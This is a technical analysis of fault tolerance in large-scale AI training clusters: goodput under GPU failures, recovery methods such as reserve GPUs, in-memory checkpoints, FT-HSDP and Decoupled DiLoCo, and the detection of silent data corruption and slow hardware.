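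These typical recoveries add up to only about 3% of the run, and other uses of the cluster took up nearly 8%, yet the run's goodput was 77%. The remaining 12% or so must have been lost mostly to repeated work and a few much longer stoppages. Reflection then changed how often it saved checkpoints, adjusted its alerts and improved its detection of faulty hardware. Goodput over the last fifth of the steps was 92.3%.

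The 77% goodput figure counts the slow steps after each restart as useful time. After a restart, the run took a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed, and 19 times it crashed again before it had fully recovered. The GPUs used 21% of their theoretical peak when running steadily but averaged 18% over all the steps, a further loss of about one-seventh. In all, Reflection lost roughly an hour to a typical restart.

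### How firm the 44% is

The 44% figure from Salpekar and colleagues, based on 10 minutes of recovery in every 18, would be exact if failures came at regular intervals. Random failures do less damage on average, because some occur during recovery, when there is less progress to lose, and long gaps between failures leave more time for training.

If failures are random and just as likely during recovery as during training, goodput is e^(−R/T), or 57%, where *R* is the recovery time (10 minutes) and *T* is the average gap between failures (18 minutes). If GPUs fail only while they are training, each cycle consists of 18 minutes of training and 10 of recovery, and goodput is 18/28, or 64%. Zhao and colleagues count recovery this second way. The true figure is probably between the two, because idle GPUs do fail but are under less strain.

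The gap between failures matters more than the method of counting. The table gives the goodput for a ten-minute recovery:

| Average gap between failures | Failures on a strict timetable | Random failures, including during recovery | Random failures, only during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes (Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs) | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| 30 minutes (Llama 3's rate) | 67% | 72% | 75% |
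| 50 minutes (rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job) | 80% | 82% | 83% |

With one failure every 50 minutes, the better-supported rate for well-maintained H100s, ordinary synchronous training on 100,000 GPUs would run about 80% of the time. Meta calculates the same figure for the method it built to replace synchronous training, but with one failure every 18 minutes. None of these percentages accounts for saving checkpoints or repeating lost steps. With saves as fast as Llama 3's and the best interval between them, saving and repeating would take another 4% of the training time with failures every 50 minutes, and nearly 7% with failures every 18 minutes.

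The 32,000-GPU production job stopped about every 2.6 hours and had a goodput of 95% to 97%, so each interruption lost at most five to eight minutes, including repeated work. If 100,000 GPUs could recover that quickly and failed every 50 minutes, they would lose roughly 10% to 15% of their time, which would make synchronous training at that scale wasteful but still possible.

### Why the two answers differ

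Meta and Epoch AI get different estimates of goodput mainly because they assume different recovery times after a GPU failure. Epoch AI's formula assumes no recovery time and gives a goodput of 95% for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with a failure every 30 minutes. Using Meta's figure of a failure every 18 minutes lowers that only to 93%. Adding Meta's ten-minute recovery time lowers it to between 53% and 60%, and Meta's method of counting accounts for the rest of the drop to 44%.

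Recovery time also sets a much lower ceiling than checkpointing does. At Llama 3's failure rate, with a ten-minute recovery at every cluster size and failures only during training, 100,000 GPUs do the work of 75,000 that never fail, 300,000 do the work of 150,000, and a million do the work of only 231,000. No cluster could do the work of more than 300,000 GPUs that never fail. If GPUs also fail during recovery, useful work peaks at a cluster of 300,000, and adding GPUs beyond that would slow the run down.

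*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a similar pattern in simulations. It assumes one interruption per chip per year, nearly six times Llama 3's rate, and tens of seconds to reconfigure the system. For ordinary synchronous training, goodput fell from 72% on 150,000 chips to 18% on 2.4 million, so sixteen times as many chips did only four times as much useful work.

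Epoch AI's conclusion can still be right, but only if recovery gets faster about as quickly as clusters grow. For example, a million GPUs with a one-minute recovery would have the same goodput as 100,000 with a ten-minute recovery. Salpekar and colleagues doubt that ordinary synchronous training can even keep recovery time steady, because restarting every connection takes longer on a bigger cluster.

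Google recovers much faster in production by not restarting the whole job. According to its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), hardware failures interrupted that model's training several times an hour, and waiting for healthy machines would have taken ten minutes or more each time. Even at two interruptions an hour, those waits would have taken up a quarter to a third of the run. Google's system instead lost tens of seconds per interruption, and *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports a goodput of 93%.

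## How training continues when part of the cluster fails

Recovery time largely determines how much of a big cluster's time is wasted, so engineers have worked to shorten it. Some methods speed up the restart without changing how the model is trained. Others let the healthy GPUs continue without the failed ones, which slightly changes how the model learns.

### Reserve GPUs

A training run restarts faster if a replacement machine is already waiting. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, the company's system for managing large training runs, which keeps such machines on standby. Each standby machine has already passed its health checks and has its software installed, and it sleeps at low power until a run needs it. ByteRobust uses past records to estimate how many machines are likely to fail at once, and keeps enough standbys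 to cover 99% of cases. A job on 1,024 machines with 16 GPUs each needs only four standbys, or 0.4% of the total. In tests on jobs of up to that size, standbys made restarts up to 11 times faster.

This calculation treats failures as independent. If a network switch fails and disconnects 32 machines, the four standbys can replace only four of them, and the job has to wait for the other 28.

Nvidia's 72-GPU racks need far more reserves, because the GPUs in a rack work as a unit and a replacement has to be on the same fast link. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) modeled the options for a Meta cluster of 1,024 racks. Each rack has 36 trays of two GPUs, and each tray is assumed to run for an average of 20,000 hours before it fails. Some part of a rack would therefore fail about every 22 days. If repairs took a day, 4%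 to 5% of the racks would be out of action at any moment, and Meta would have to keep 8.6% of its racks spare to be safe. If each rack instead trained on 64 GPUs and kept 8 spare, it could keep training after losing four trays, and Meta would need only 1.4% of its racks as spares.

In the model, the share of all GPU time spent on productive work is nearly the same with reserves in each rack (68.5%) as without them (68.8%). But the idle GPUs leave more electricity for the working ones, which then run 3.4% faster. Overall, the 64-GPU arrangement is about 2% ahead.

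Prometheus trains on 64 of every 72 GPUs and keeps the other eight in reserve, according to ServerNews. When a working GPU fails, a reserve GPU takes over. The failure still interrupts training, but recovery is much quicker. Reflection also trains on 64 of every 72 GPUs. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* explains that the company picks the 16 best-performing servers of the 18 in each rack and runs lower-priority jobs on the other two until the main run needs them. A company can therefore keep its reserve GPUs busy if it has other work that it can stop at short notice.

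### Checkpoints in the memory of other machines

A replacement machine starts without its share of the model, so the run has to load a checkpoint and repeat the steps completed since it was saved. A recent checkpoint leaves fewer steps to repeat, and one stored nearby loads faster.

ByteRobust saves a checkpoint at every step and keeps the copies in the main memory of other servers. It sends them when training isn't using the network, so saving slows training by less than 0.9%. After a failure, the run repeats about one step of work, whereas a run that saved every 30 minutes would lose 15 minutes on average.

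Where ByteRobust stores each backup copy matters because it often removes healthy machines along with faulty ones. When a job hangs and it isn't obvious which machine is faulty, ByteRobust evicts the whole group that seems to be involved. In a 9,600-GPU job, that may be eight machines, of which only one or two are faulty. Leaving the healthy ones idle for a while wastes less GPU time than keeping thousands of GPUs waiting for a diagnosis. ByteRobust therefore stores each backup outside the groups that the original's machine belongs to, so that an eviction doesn't remove both.

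Engineers fairly often stop long runs to change the code or data, and these stops made up 17% of the incidents ByteDance recorded over three months. To avoid some of them, ByteRobust holds non-urgent changes for up to 24 hours, so that if a failure forces a restart in that time, the changes can be applied during the same restart.

With all of this in place, ByteDance trained a model of more than 70 billion weights on 9,600 GPUs for three months, with goodput of up to 97%. Wan and colleagues list 175 incidents for that run, or about one every 12 hours. If the list is complete, the lost 3% averages about 22 minutes per incident. Most restarts took only a minute or two once ByteRobust had located the fault, so the rest of the time must have gone mainly to finding faults and to a few hard cases. Goodput was therefore high in large part because the run seldom stopped. At the same rate of incidents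 per GPU, with 22 minutes lost to each, a run on 100,000 GPUs would lose about 30% of its time.

Researchers have made recovery much faster than that, but only on small clusters. Zhao and colleagues save only the data that no other GPU already holds, which shrinks the checkpoint to a tenth or less, and they load the model while the network connections are still forming. On 128 GPUs, this reduced recovery from about 1,000 seconds to 29. *Leto* (2026) measured an existing combination of in-memory checkpoints and a standby that has already started up, and found that recovery still took tens of seconds on 64 GPUs. It proposes recovering on the surviving hardware instead.

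A system called AccelPact repairs a failed run without a checkpoint, using the data still in GPU memory. *Zero-I/O Fault Recovery for Sharded Deep Learning via Dynamic Framework Dependency Rebinding* (2026) tests it on 16 GPUs by deliberately causing a communication fault. The repair took less than a second, and goodput was 1.2 times that of an ordinary restart. But 18 of the 19 minutes saved came from not repeating five very long steps. A run that already saves a checkpoint at every step would gain much less.

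None of these small tests reaches the scale at which just reconnecting the GPUs takes minutes. To address that problem, Meta stopped restarting every GPU when some fail.

### Restarting one replica while the others continue

Salpekar and colleagues call their method Fault Tolerant Hybrid-Shared Data Parallelism, or FT-HSDP. Replicas communicate only to add up their gradients, so when one fails, the others can keep training if the software leaves it out of the sum.

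Nvidia's standard communication library can't drop a member mid-run, so Meta wrote its own gradient exchange, which is about as fast as Nvidia's. The servers' CPUs control which members take part and how each error is handled, while the GPUs move the data. Meta also keeps each replica within one building, because messages between buildings take 30 times as long as messages within a rack. Only the gradient exchange crosses between buildings.

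A failure and recovery go like this:

1. **Noticing the failure.** The healthy replicas wait for gradients that don't arrive, and give up after 60 seconds.
2. **Dropping the replica.** The software rebuilds the exchange without the broken replica. Each healthy replica then checks whether all its own GPUs had finished adding up the gradients. If they had, it updates its weights and moves on. Otherwise it discards the gradients and repeats the step.
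3. **Rebuilding.** Meta replaces the faulty machine and restarts the broken replica, which takes about ten minutes. The others continue training.
4. **Catching up.** Suppose the healthy replicas are about to train step 100 when the rebuilt one is ready. While they work on that step, it copies the weights and optimizer records from the end of step 99 out of their servers' memory.
5. **Rejoining.** At the end of step 100, the healthy replicas contribute their gradients and the rebuilt one contributes zeros.

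The zeros spare the other replicas a wait. Normally a machine that copies a checkpoint is out of date by the time it has finished, because the others have moved on. Here, with twelve replicas, of which the twelfth is rejoining, every one of them computes the same thing:

> weights after step 100 = update(weights after step 99, g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₁ + 0)

The rebuilt replica starts with the same weights as the others and receives the same sum, so it ends with the same weights without having trained on any data. All twelve replicas then begin step 101 together. The rebuilt replica resumes its own data exactly where it stopped, so the model doesn't skip or repeat any text.

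Smaller replicas would limit the damage from each failure, but every replica has to hold the whole model, so memory runs short if there are too many. Meta has settled on 10 to 20 replicas.

### The test on 98,000 GPUs

Meta tried FT-HSDP once at full size, training a model with several trillion weights on 12 replicas of 8,192 H100s each, spread across four buildings. When engineers deliberately killed a replica, training stalled for about three minutes, then continued on the other eleven at the same speed per GPU. When the twelfth replica rejoined, training stalled again for about 100 seconds, mostly because the first step after a restart is slow.

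That makes nearly five minutes in total, yet Salpekar and colleagues report a total stall of three minutes, compared with ten for ordinary recovery. They seem to have subtracted the time saved by two repairs they made after the test. One removes a 45-second delay caused by equipment that smooths sudden changes in power use, and the other fixes a bug that wasted another 45 seconds. They had not yet repeated the test with these repairs.

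The much-quoted rise in goodput from 44% to 80% is a calculation based on those three minutes. In every 18 minutes, the run has 8 minutes at full strength, a 3-minute stall, and 7 minutes with eleven of the twelve replicas:

> (8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%

The paper prints 11/18 where 11/12 belongs, which would give 68%, but its answer of 80% is right. The same sum with the stalls that Meta measured gives 72%. At the better-supported rate of one failure every 50 minutes, FT-HSDP still helps, but by less:

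| Time between failures | Whole job restarts (10-minute stall) | FT-HSDP, stalls as measured | FT-HSDP, 3-minute stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 44% | 72% | 80% |
| 50 minutes | 80% | 90% | 93% |

### Whether the model suffers

When a replica is missing, each step trains on less text than planned, about 8% less if one of twelve is gone. Engineers normally choose the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, to suit the amount of text per step. Replicas that keep leaving and returning change that amount, which could in principle harm the model.

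Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 256 GPUs. They trained several mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token (3 billion in this case), on 500 billion tokens of text. From 200 billion tokens onward, they deliberately shut down replicas. In the harshest setting, they shut down three replicas at once for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. The models' errors fluctuated more during the failures, but by the end the researchers couldn't distinguish these models from ones trained without failures, either on the training text or on separate tests of coding, math, reasoning and general text. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the share of healthy replicas removed much of the fluctuation.

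The full-scale run used 384 times as many GPUs as the small test and a model roughly a thousand times larger. It was too short to show anything about final quality, and Salpekar and colleagues admit that extrapolating from the small test is questionable. They reply that hardly anyone can afford to train a frontier model twice for comparison, and that laboratories routinely choose training settings from small experiments. In theory, losing a replica should also do little harm, because all the replicas that take part in a step have identical weights. A step with one missing is therefore an ordinary training step on a slightly smaller batch. But the small test would not have revealed an instability that appears only in very large models.

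*LiveR* (2026) gives some further evidence that a run can change size without damage. It moves a model between different numbers of GPUs in the background while training continues. On 32 GPUs, it made 47 such changes in a day and kept goodput at 99.5%, compared with 91% and 93% for systems that restart. In a separate check, changing the number of GPUs left the training results identical to the last bit. However, these changes were in the number of available machines, which is less disruptive than a crash.

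### What Prometheus pays for its goodput

Besides keeping GPUs in reserve, Prometheus isolates a failure in one copy of the model while the other copies repeat the interrupted step and continue, ServerNews reports. FT-HSDP works in broadly the same way. Lee and colleagues report more than 85% goodput for Muse Wonder in pre-training and more than 90% in reinforcement learning.

The 85% figure is more impressive if the run used more GPUs. At Muse Wonder's rate of interruptions, 100,000 GPUs would reach about 87% with FT-HSDP and a three-minute stall, but only about 64% if the whole job restarted each time. On 30,000 GPUs, ordinary ten-minute restarts would give 89%.

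Reinforcement learning probably does better because most of its GPUs don't have to run in sync. They run copies of the model that attempt tasks, and a smaller group of GPUs, the trainer, uses the results to adjust the weights. In Reflection's run on about 10,500 GPUs, 4 to 5.5 GPUs made attempts for every one in the trainer. When a machine making attempts fails, the software replaces it and sends new work to other machines, while the trainer keeps running. When a fault took down several racks at once, Reflection lost only about 7% of the groups of attempts in one batch. A failure in the trainer still forces a restart from a checkpoint, but the trainer contains only a fifth or a sixth of the GPUs, so most failures happen outside it.

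Neither of Meta's percentages includes the cost of the reserves. If goodput counted the 8 reserve GPUs in each rack as lost time, it could never exceed 64/72, or 89%, and Meta reports more than 90% for reinforcement learning. So goodput must be a share of the working GPUs' time, unless Meta's reinforcement learning also puts the reserves to work. The productive share of all the GPU time that Meta pays for is then:

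> pre-training: 64/72 × 85% = 76%
>
> reinforcement learning: 64/72 × 90% = 80%

These are minimums, since Meta says "more than" in both cases. If giving the idle GPUs' electricity to the others makes them 3.4% faster, as in the model by Quirk and colleagues, pre-training gets the equivalent of about 78%. Keeping a few spare racks would lower that by about a percentage point. All these figures are higher than the 68.5% that the same model gives for a cluster that takes a minute to detect each failure and six to restart the whole job.

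For comparison, Llama 3's training run had a goodput of just over 90% on far fewer GPUs. Ignoring any reserves Meta kept for that run, each useful hour of pre-training on Prometheus takes about a fifth more GPU time than it did for Llama 3. That is a real expense on a cluster of this size, but frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, enough to make up for the extra fifth in about six weeks.

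### Training across distant sites

FT-HSDP still makes every replica exchange gradients at every step, so each failure temporarily stalls the whole run. At Prometheus's current failure rate, a run on a million GPUs would have a failure about every three minutes. If each failure stalled training for three minutes, the run would make almost no progress. Exchanging gradients at every step also requires a very fast network between buildings, which is harder to provide when they are farther apart.

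Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes the network Meta is building, a layer of equipment that connects thousands of GPUs across several data centers and regions. Lee and colleagues expect the full million GPUs to work "in lockstep".

Google DeepMind has looked for ways to need less communication. In DiLoCo, which its researchers introduced in 2023, the cluster consists of several learners, each with its own copy of the model. A learner trains alone for a number of steps and then reports how far its weights have moved. With *M* learners, the system averages these movements:

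> Δ = (1/M) × Σ (old shared weights − learner's new weights)

A second optimizer then treats Δ as a gradient to update the shared weights, and every learner continues from there. If the learners do this every 24 steps, the traffic between them falls by a factor of 24. A 2025 version spreads the traffic out by dividing the model into fragments and sending them at different times while training continues. But in both versions each learner has to keep pace with the others, and one failure can still stop them all.

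*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* removes that requirement. A central program, the synchronizer, runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips. It collects fragments from whichever learners are ready and gives more influence to those that have processed more text. A broken learner doesn't take part until it has recovered. The learners never have exactly the same weights, so this method changes training more than FT-HSDP does. The system records the order of events so that engineers can debug a run by replaying it exactly.

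In Google DeepMind's simulation, eight learners with a total of 1.2 million chips had a goodput of 88%, compared with 27% for ordinary synchronous training. A more flexible form of synchronous training, which pauses briefly and then continues on fewer chips, had a goodput of 58%. Google used a similar method for Gemini 2.5.

But the simulated chips fail about six times as often as those in Prometheus. At Prometheus's rate, a million GPUs would have about as many failures an hour as 150,000 of the simulated chips. With that many simulated chips, the flexible synchronous version has a goodput of 88%, compared with 98% for eight learners. So synchronous training could remain workable on a million GPUs if a company can drop and restore parts of a cluster within tens of seconds, as the simulation assumes. Looser synchronization has a stronger advantage in communication, since Decoupled DiLoCo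 needs about a hundredth of the network capacity between learners. It can also use chips that are free for only part of the day. In one experiment, the number of learners rose at times from 4 to as many as 16, and training took 62% of the usual time, compared with 80% for synchronous training with the same extra chips.

The cost in model quality depends on how loose the synchronization is. Google DeepMind trained a model of 2 billion weights on a mix of faster and slower chips, with three different rules for how long the synchronizer waits:

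| The synchronizer waits for | Goodput | Average score on text tests | Average score on image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| any one learner | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| any one learner, plus a short grace period | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without a grace period, the synchronizer usually merged one learner's work at a time, and the model was much worse, especially with images. A grace period of up to one training step was enough to merge several learners' work together and restore nearly all of the quality.

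With the grace period, larger models performed nearly as well as they did with ordinary training. A model with 5 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens with eight learners and simulated failures for a cluster of 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training without failures. A mixture-of-experts model also matched ordinary training on average, but it scored about four points lower on image captioning, with or without simulated failures.

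The failures in all these experiments were simulated, and the real runs used only thousands of chips. The largest model had 9 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many as Microsoft's MAI-Base-1. Google DeepMind finds that Decoupled DiLoCo compares better with ordinary training as models grow, which is encouraging for frontier training, but a small loss of quality would matter more at that scale. If a model trained this way needed 10% more text to reach the same quality, the extra training would cancel nearly all the gain from raising goodput from 88% to 98%.

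## Hardware errors that do not stop the run

Some hardware faults do not crash the training run, so engineers may not know that anything is wrong. In silent data corruption, a defective chip produces a wrong number and training continues with it. A slow GPU or network link delays results without making them incorrect.

### How one wrong number reaches every replica

GPU memory has error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the chip correct one flipped bit and detect two. The circuits that do the arithmetic have much less protection. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that long, intensive use slowly changes the electrical resistance of the circuits until some calculations come out wrong. These GPUs had normal-looking temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts.

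The errors are also hard to reproduce. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, ran the same small training program 50 times on a GPU they knew to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to matrix multiplication and repeated one multiplication 920,000 times. The correct answer was about −8.6×10^20, but on rare occasions the GPU returned a number near zero, a large positive number, or infinity. The fault appeared only when the inputs were in certain ranges.

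The size of an error depends on which bit is wrong. Most large models train partly in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight bits for the exponent. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, give the effect of flipping exponent bit *j*, counting from zero. The number's size changes by a factor of:

> 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0, or 2^(−2^j) if it was 1

Flipping the lowest exponent bit doubles or halves the number. Flipping bit 6 of the exponent multiplies or divides it by 2^64, about 2×10^19. Flipping one of the seven bits that hold the digits has a far smaller effect, changing the number by at most half.

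If one of Llama 3's 128 replicas produces a bad gradient, the error reaches every replica because they share the summed gradient. The replicas still match each other afterward, so comparing their weights would not detect the error. Averaging makes the error 128 times smaller, which can hide a small error but hardly helps if the gradient is 10^19 times too large.

Training software usually guards against huge gradients by clipping them. If the overall size of the gradients exceeds a limit, the software multiplies all of them by the limit divided by that size. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that an infinite overall size makes this multiplier zero. The step's gradients then become zero, and the optimizer moves the weights using only its averages of past gradients. They argue that on a cluster, one bad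 number would waste every GPU's work for that step, but they observed the effect only on a single GPU.

Salpekar and colleagues describe a real case in a model with 2 trillion weights. Weights are normally small fractions, but 32 neighboring ones suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. All 32 were in the same layer and the same expert (one of the alternative blocks that a mixture-of-experts model chooses between). The engineers worked out which server held that part of the model and used diagnostic tools to confirm it was faulty.

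### How often it happens

Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. Google's estimate for Gemini is similar, at one every week or two. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites both figures. Interruptions were more frequent on Meta's later 32,000-GPU job, where numerical errors caused 37, or one every two days. The investigations that traced them to seven faulty servers each took several hours to several days.

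These figures cover only the errors that someone noticed. To find the others, Lei and colleagues built AEGIS, a system that checks calculations while training continues. In 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the 18 had caused a visible failure, so engineers would probably have missed the other 15.

ByteDance's 18 corruption incidents in 35 million GPU-hours work out to one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Interruptions of all kinds were about 40 times as frequent in Llama 3's training. At ByteDance's rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would have a corruption incident every 19 hours, and a run on a million GPUs about every two hours.

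Removing faulty GPUs should lower the rate. AEGIS found 13 incidents in the first half of its deployment and five in the second, though a split that uneven would happen by chance about one time in ten. But new faults keep appearing as GPUs age, so operators need to keep testing them after deployment. Among the defects Zheng and colleagues tracked, only a quarter showed up in tests before deployment, while 40% emerged after about a year of use.

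### What the errors do to a model

Most hidden errors do no measurable harm, but a few can ruin a model. Ma and colleagues tested 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn for producing wrong results. They paired each with a healthy server and trained the same model on both, running every operation in a fixed order. Two healthy servers then gave identical results, so any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

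They made the comparison at three levels. First, they corrected the faulty server after each block of the model to see how often single calculations went wrong. On the worst server, nearly 3% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, while three servers made no errors in this test. Next, they let errors build up within a training step and corrected the weights afterward. The error in the gradients never exceeded 5.1% of their true size.

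Finally, they let the errors accumulate. In pre-training, the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) stayed almost identical to that on the healthy server, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy server's. They drifted about as fast on servers that seldom made errors as on servers that often did. Apparently even a tiny disturbance can set training on a different path, much as a different random order of the data would, but that path need not lead to a worse model.

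Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a particular task, usually went just as well on the faulty servers. But on one of them, the loss shot up near the end of training on a reading-comprehension task. The finished model scored 0%, compared with 91% for the model trained on the healthy server.

Faulty servers are rare, so other researchers simulate the faults. *LLM-PRISM* reports 7,664 complete training runs on 16 GPUs, with a simulated permanent defect in one GPU. The error patterns came from a simulation of the H100's circuits. Depending on the number format, between 57% and 76% of the models were as good as normal ones. Defects that caused errors in 1% of training steps or fewer had no measurable effect on how well the models predicted text.

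Some of the remaining runs crashed, which wasted time but kept a damaged model from going unnoticed. Others finished with a visibly worse loss. In still others the loss looked normal, but the models did slightly worse on language tests. With 8-bit numbers, 42% of runs crashed and only 0.5% finished with a worse model. With one of the 16-bit formats, 17% crashed and 11% finished with a worse model.

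Altenbernd and colleagues measured the damage in lost training steps. They trained models of 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights on a single GPU and flipped exponent bits in the calculations that produce gradients, choosing the places where errors did the most damage. A fault occurred about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps. After 10,000 steps, the models were 3,000 to 4,000 steps behind models trained without faults, so each fault set training back 30 to 40 steps. At 40 steps each, Llama 3's six known events would have set its training back 240 steps out of a planned 1.2 million.

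Xia and colleagues found that many of the large jumps in the loss caused by hardware errors faded as training continued. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier words the model attends to, barely moved the loss at first but did the most lasting damage of any errors in the forward pass.

### What small models can show

Small models are useful for working out how errors spread and which ones matter, because researchers can train thousands of them and change one thing at a time. They are much less useful for estimating how often a frontier model would suffer serious damage. Meta's 2-trillion-weight model has about 16,000 times as many weights as the smallest model in *LLM-PRISM*. The simulated faults are also far more frequent than real ones, which would make the damage look worse. Testing on one GPU exaggerates the damage further, because it leaves out the averaging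 across replicas.

Other differences could make tests on small models understate the risk. Small models have short training runs, and large models may be less stable. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, a study on real faulty hardware, reports that calculations broke down completely when training larger models. Lei and colleagues also describe an incident at ByteDance in which corruption made the loss jump in a run on around 10,000 GPUs, so averaging across many replicas doesn't always protect a run.

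### Finding the faulty GPU

The simplest precaution is to test every GPU before using it, but tests can miss defects because many appear only with particular calculations and inputs. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's thorough tests, which take hours, on eight machines that had corrupted training, and the tests caught only two. All eight had passed an earlier screening, so their defects were harder to detect than most, but Zheng and colleagues also found that such tools caught only 30% of their defective GPUs.

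**Watching the loss** adds almost no overhead. Lockwood's notes on *Silent data corruption* recommend checking for sudden jumps in the loss and for infinite or undefined results, then rerunning from a checkpoint to see whether the problem recurs. But watching the loss and the size of the gradients caught only a quarter of the defective GPUs in Zheng and colleagues' records. In tests with simulated faults, the warning from the loss came 127 steps late on average.

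A jump in the loss can also come from bad data or a software bug, and engineers usually suspect those first. Engineers at ByteDance restarted one run repeatedly from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped in at least six of ten attempts, at different steps, while others went smoothly. A software bug would normally cause the jump at the same step each time, so they suspected the hardware.

**Recomputing the last step** is a quicker way to respond to an error. Altenbernd and colleagues' software checks for a sudden change in how far the weights move and repeats the step if it finds one. This slowed training by about 1% and brought the final loss back to the fault-free level. However, the researchers switched off the simulated fault during the repeat, and a real fault might recur. When Xia and colleagues tested the same approach on their own models, it slowed training by 11% to 12% and left some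 of the damage.

**Repeating a computation on other GPUs** is the most reliable way to find the defective one. This works only if healthy GPUs give exactly the same answer. They normally don't, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which the GPU adds the numbers. ByteDance now fixes that order in its training runs. With the order fixed, Zheng and colleagues measured a change of less than 0.01% in the time per step and a 70% drop in debugging time.

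ByteDance uses a system called SDCHunter when engineers see something suspicious. It reloads a checkpoint, divides the replicas into two halves and gives both the same data. Each half produces short digital fingerprints of its results, and a mismatch shows which group of machines contains the fault. Diagnosis used to take days, but ByteDance now removes that group, resumes training within an hour and finds the exact GPU later. The replay is less than 4% slower than normal training and needs fewer than 100 steps.

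Rarer faults take much more computing to find by replay. Zheng and colleagues estimate that an older replay method would use 29% as much computing as the whole training run to find a GPU that visibly disturbed the loss once in 1,000 steps. If the GPU did so only once in 10,000 steps, the method would use nearly three times as much computing as the whole run.

**Continuous checking** removes the need to wait for a suspicious sign. Ma and colleagues suggest adding a spare replica that repeats another replica's work, switching to a different one at each step. With 128 replicas, this would check each one every 128 steps and require 0.8% more GPUs, compared with 8% more for the 12 large replicas of FT-HSDP.

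AEGIS is cheaper because it checks a matrix multiplication without repeating it. If *A* and *B* are matrices and **1** is a column of ones, then:

> (A × B) × **1** = A × (B × **1**)

The left side adds up each row of the finished product. For square matrices with *n* rows, the right side computes the same totals with about n² multiplications. The product itself takes n³, so the check is a tiny fraction of the work when *n* is in the thousands.

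Ma and colleagues had tried this kind of check and found it unreliable. One difficulty is that rounding to 16 bits also makes the totals differ. Lei and colleagues therefore add up the more precise 32-bit results inside the chip, before it rounds them. In their tests, this caught errors about 10,000 times smaller. AEGIS then recalculates any suspicious result when the GPU would otherwise be idle.

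AEGIS also checks computations that training already does twice. To save memory, the software often discards results from the forward pass and computes them again for the backward pass. On a healthy GPU, the two versions match exactly. Comparing them revealed 12 of the 18 incidents. In production, AEGIS slowed training by only 0.86%, partly because it checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications. Other tests later found only one more faulty GPU, though they may also have missed some errors.

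Small errors are the hardest to catch. Xia and colleagues corrupted different numbers of values in the forward pass of two models and measured how often their system, TrainSDC, raised an alarm:

| Corrupted values per fault | Detected in Llama 3.2-1B | Detected in Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |

TrainSDC missed more than half of the smallest faults, but most of the errors it missed did little damage, and the protected models ended up almost identical to fault-free ones. It caught every error injected directly into the queries and keys because it computes them twice. It also multiplies the gradients by 2^15 during the backward pass and divides them by the same factor before the update. Larger numbers have more exponent bits set to 1, so a flipped bit is more likely to shrink a gradient than to make it much larger. The whole system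 slowed training by 1.65% on one model and 6.76% on the other.

### Slow GPUs and links

In synchronous training, one GPU that takes 10% longer on each step slows the whole cluster as much as switching off 9% of its GPUs would.

*MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) lists overheating, faulty network cards and deteriorating optical links among the causes of slowdowns. *GUARD* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) adds badly configured CPUs. Ferrero and colleagues cite the Greyhound study, in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average, and note that hardware faults can last much longer. A 72-minute slowdown that cuts a run's speed by 14% wastes about as much time as a ten-minute restart.

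*Holmes* (2025) reports that, across tens of thousands of GPUs, some training steps took more than twice as long as normal. These slow steps added more to training time than failures did. Goodput figures can leave out this loss, as they did for the slow steps after Beam's restarts.

Ordinary health checks often miss slow machines because they mainly test whether a GPU works correctly. Meta looks for slow machines by timing the gradient exchange and other group transfers. A slow GPU joins each transfer last and waits the least, so software can identify it by its low total waiting time. Salpekar and colleagues' tool analyzes a job on 32,000 GPUs in under five seconds. In tests on about 1,500 deliberately caused hangs, a related problem, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

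Engineers can replace a slow machine once they find it, and software can route data around a slow link. In Ferrero and colleagues' simulation of 16 GPUs, reducing the speed of one GPU's connection slowed the whole data exchange to match. Rerouting data around the slow connection made the exchange up to seven times faster. Their working prototype has only eight GPUs, and the results for large clusters are simulated.

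### A nuisance or a limit

The time lost to silent data corruption depends on how fast operators can find the faulty GPU. At ByteDance's rate of one incident every 19 hours on 100,000 GPUs, a run that stopped for a day each time would lose more than half its time. With the one-hour recovery that ByteDance now reports, it would lose 5%. If constant checks identified the faulty GPU at once and the run needed only a ten-minute restart, it would lose about 1% to restarts and roughly another 1% to the checks. Each GPU checks its own work, so the share of time spent on checks shouldn't grow with the cluster.

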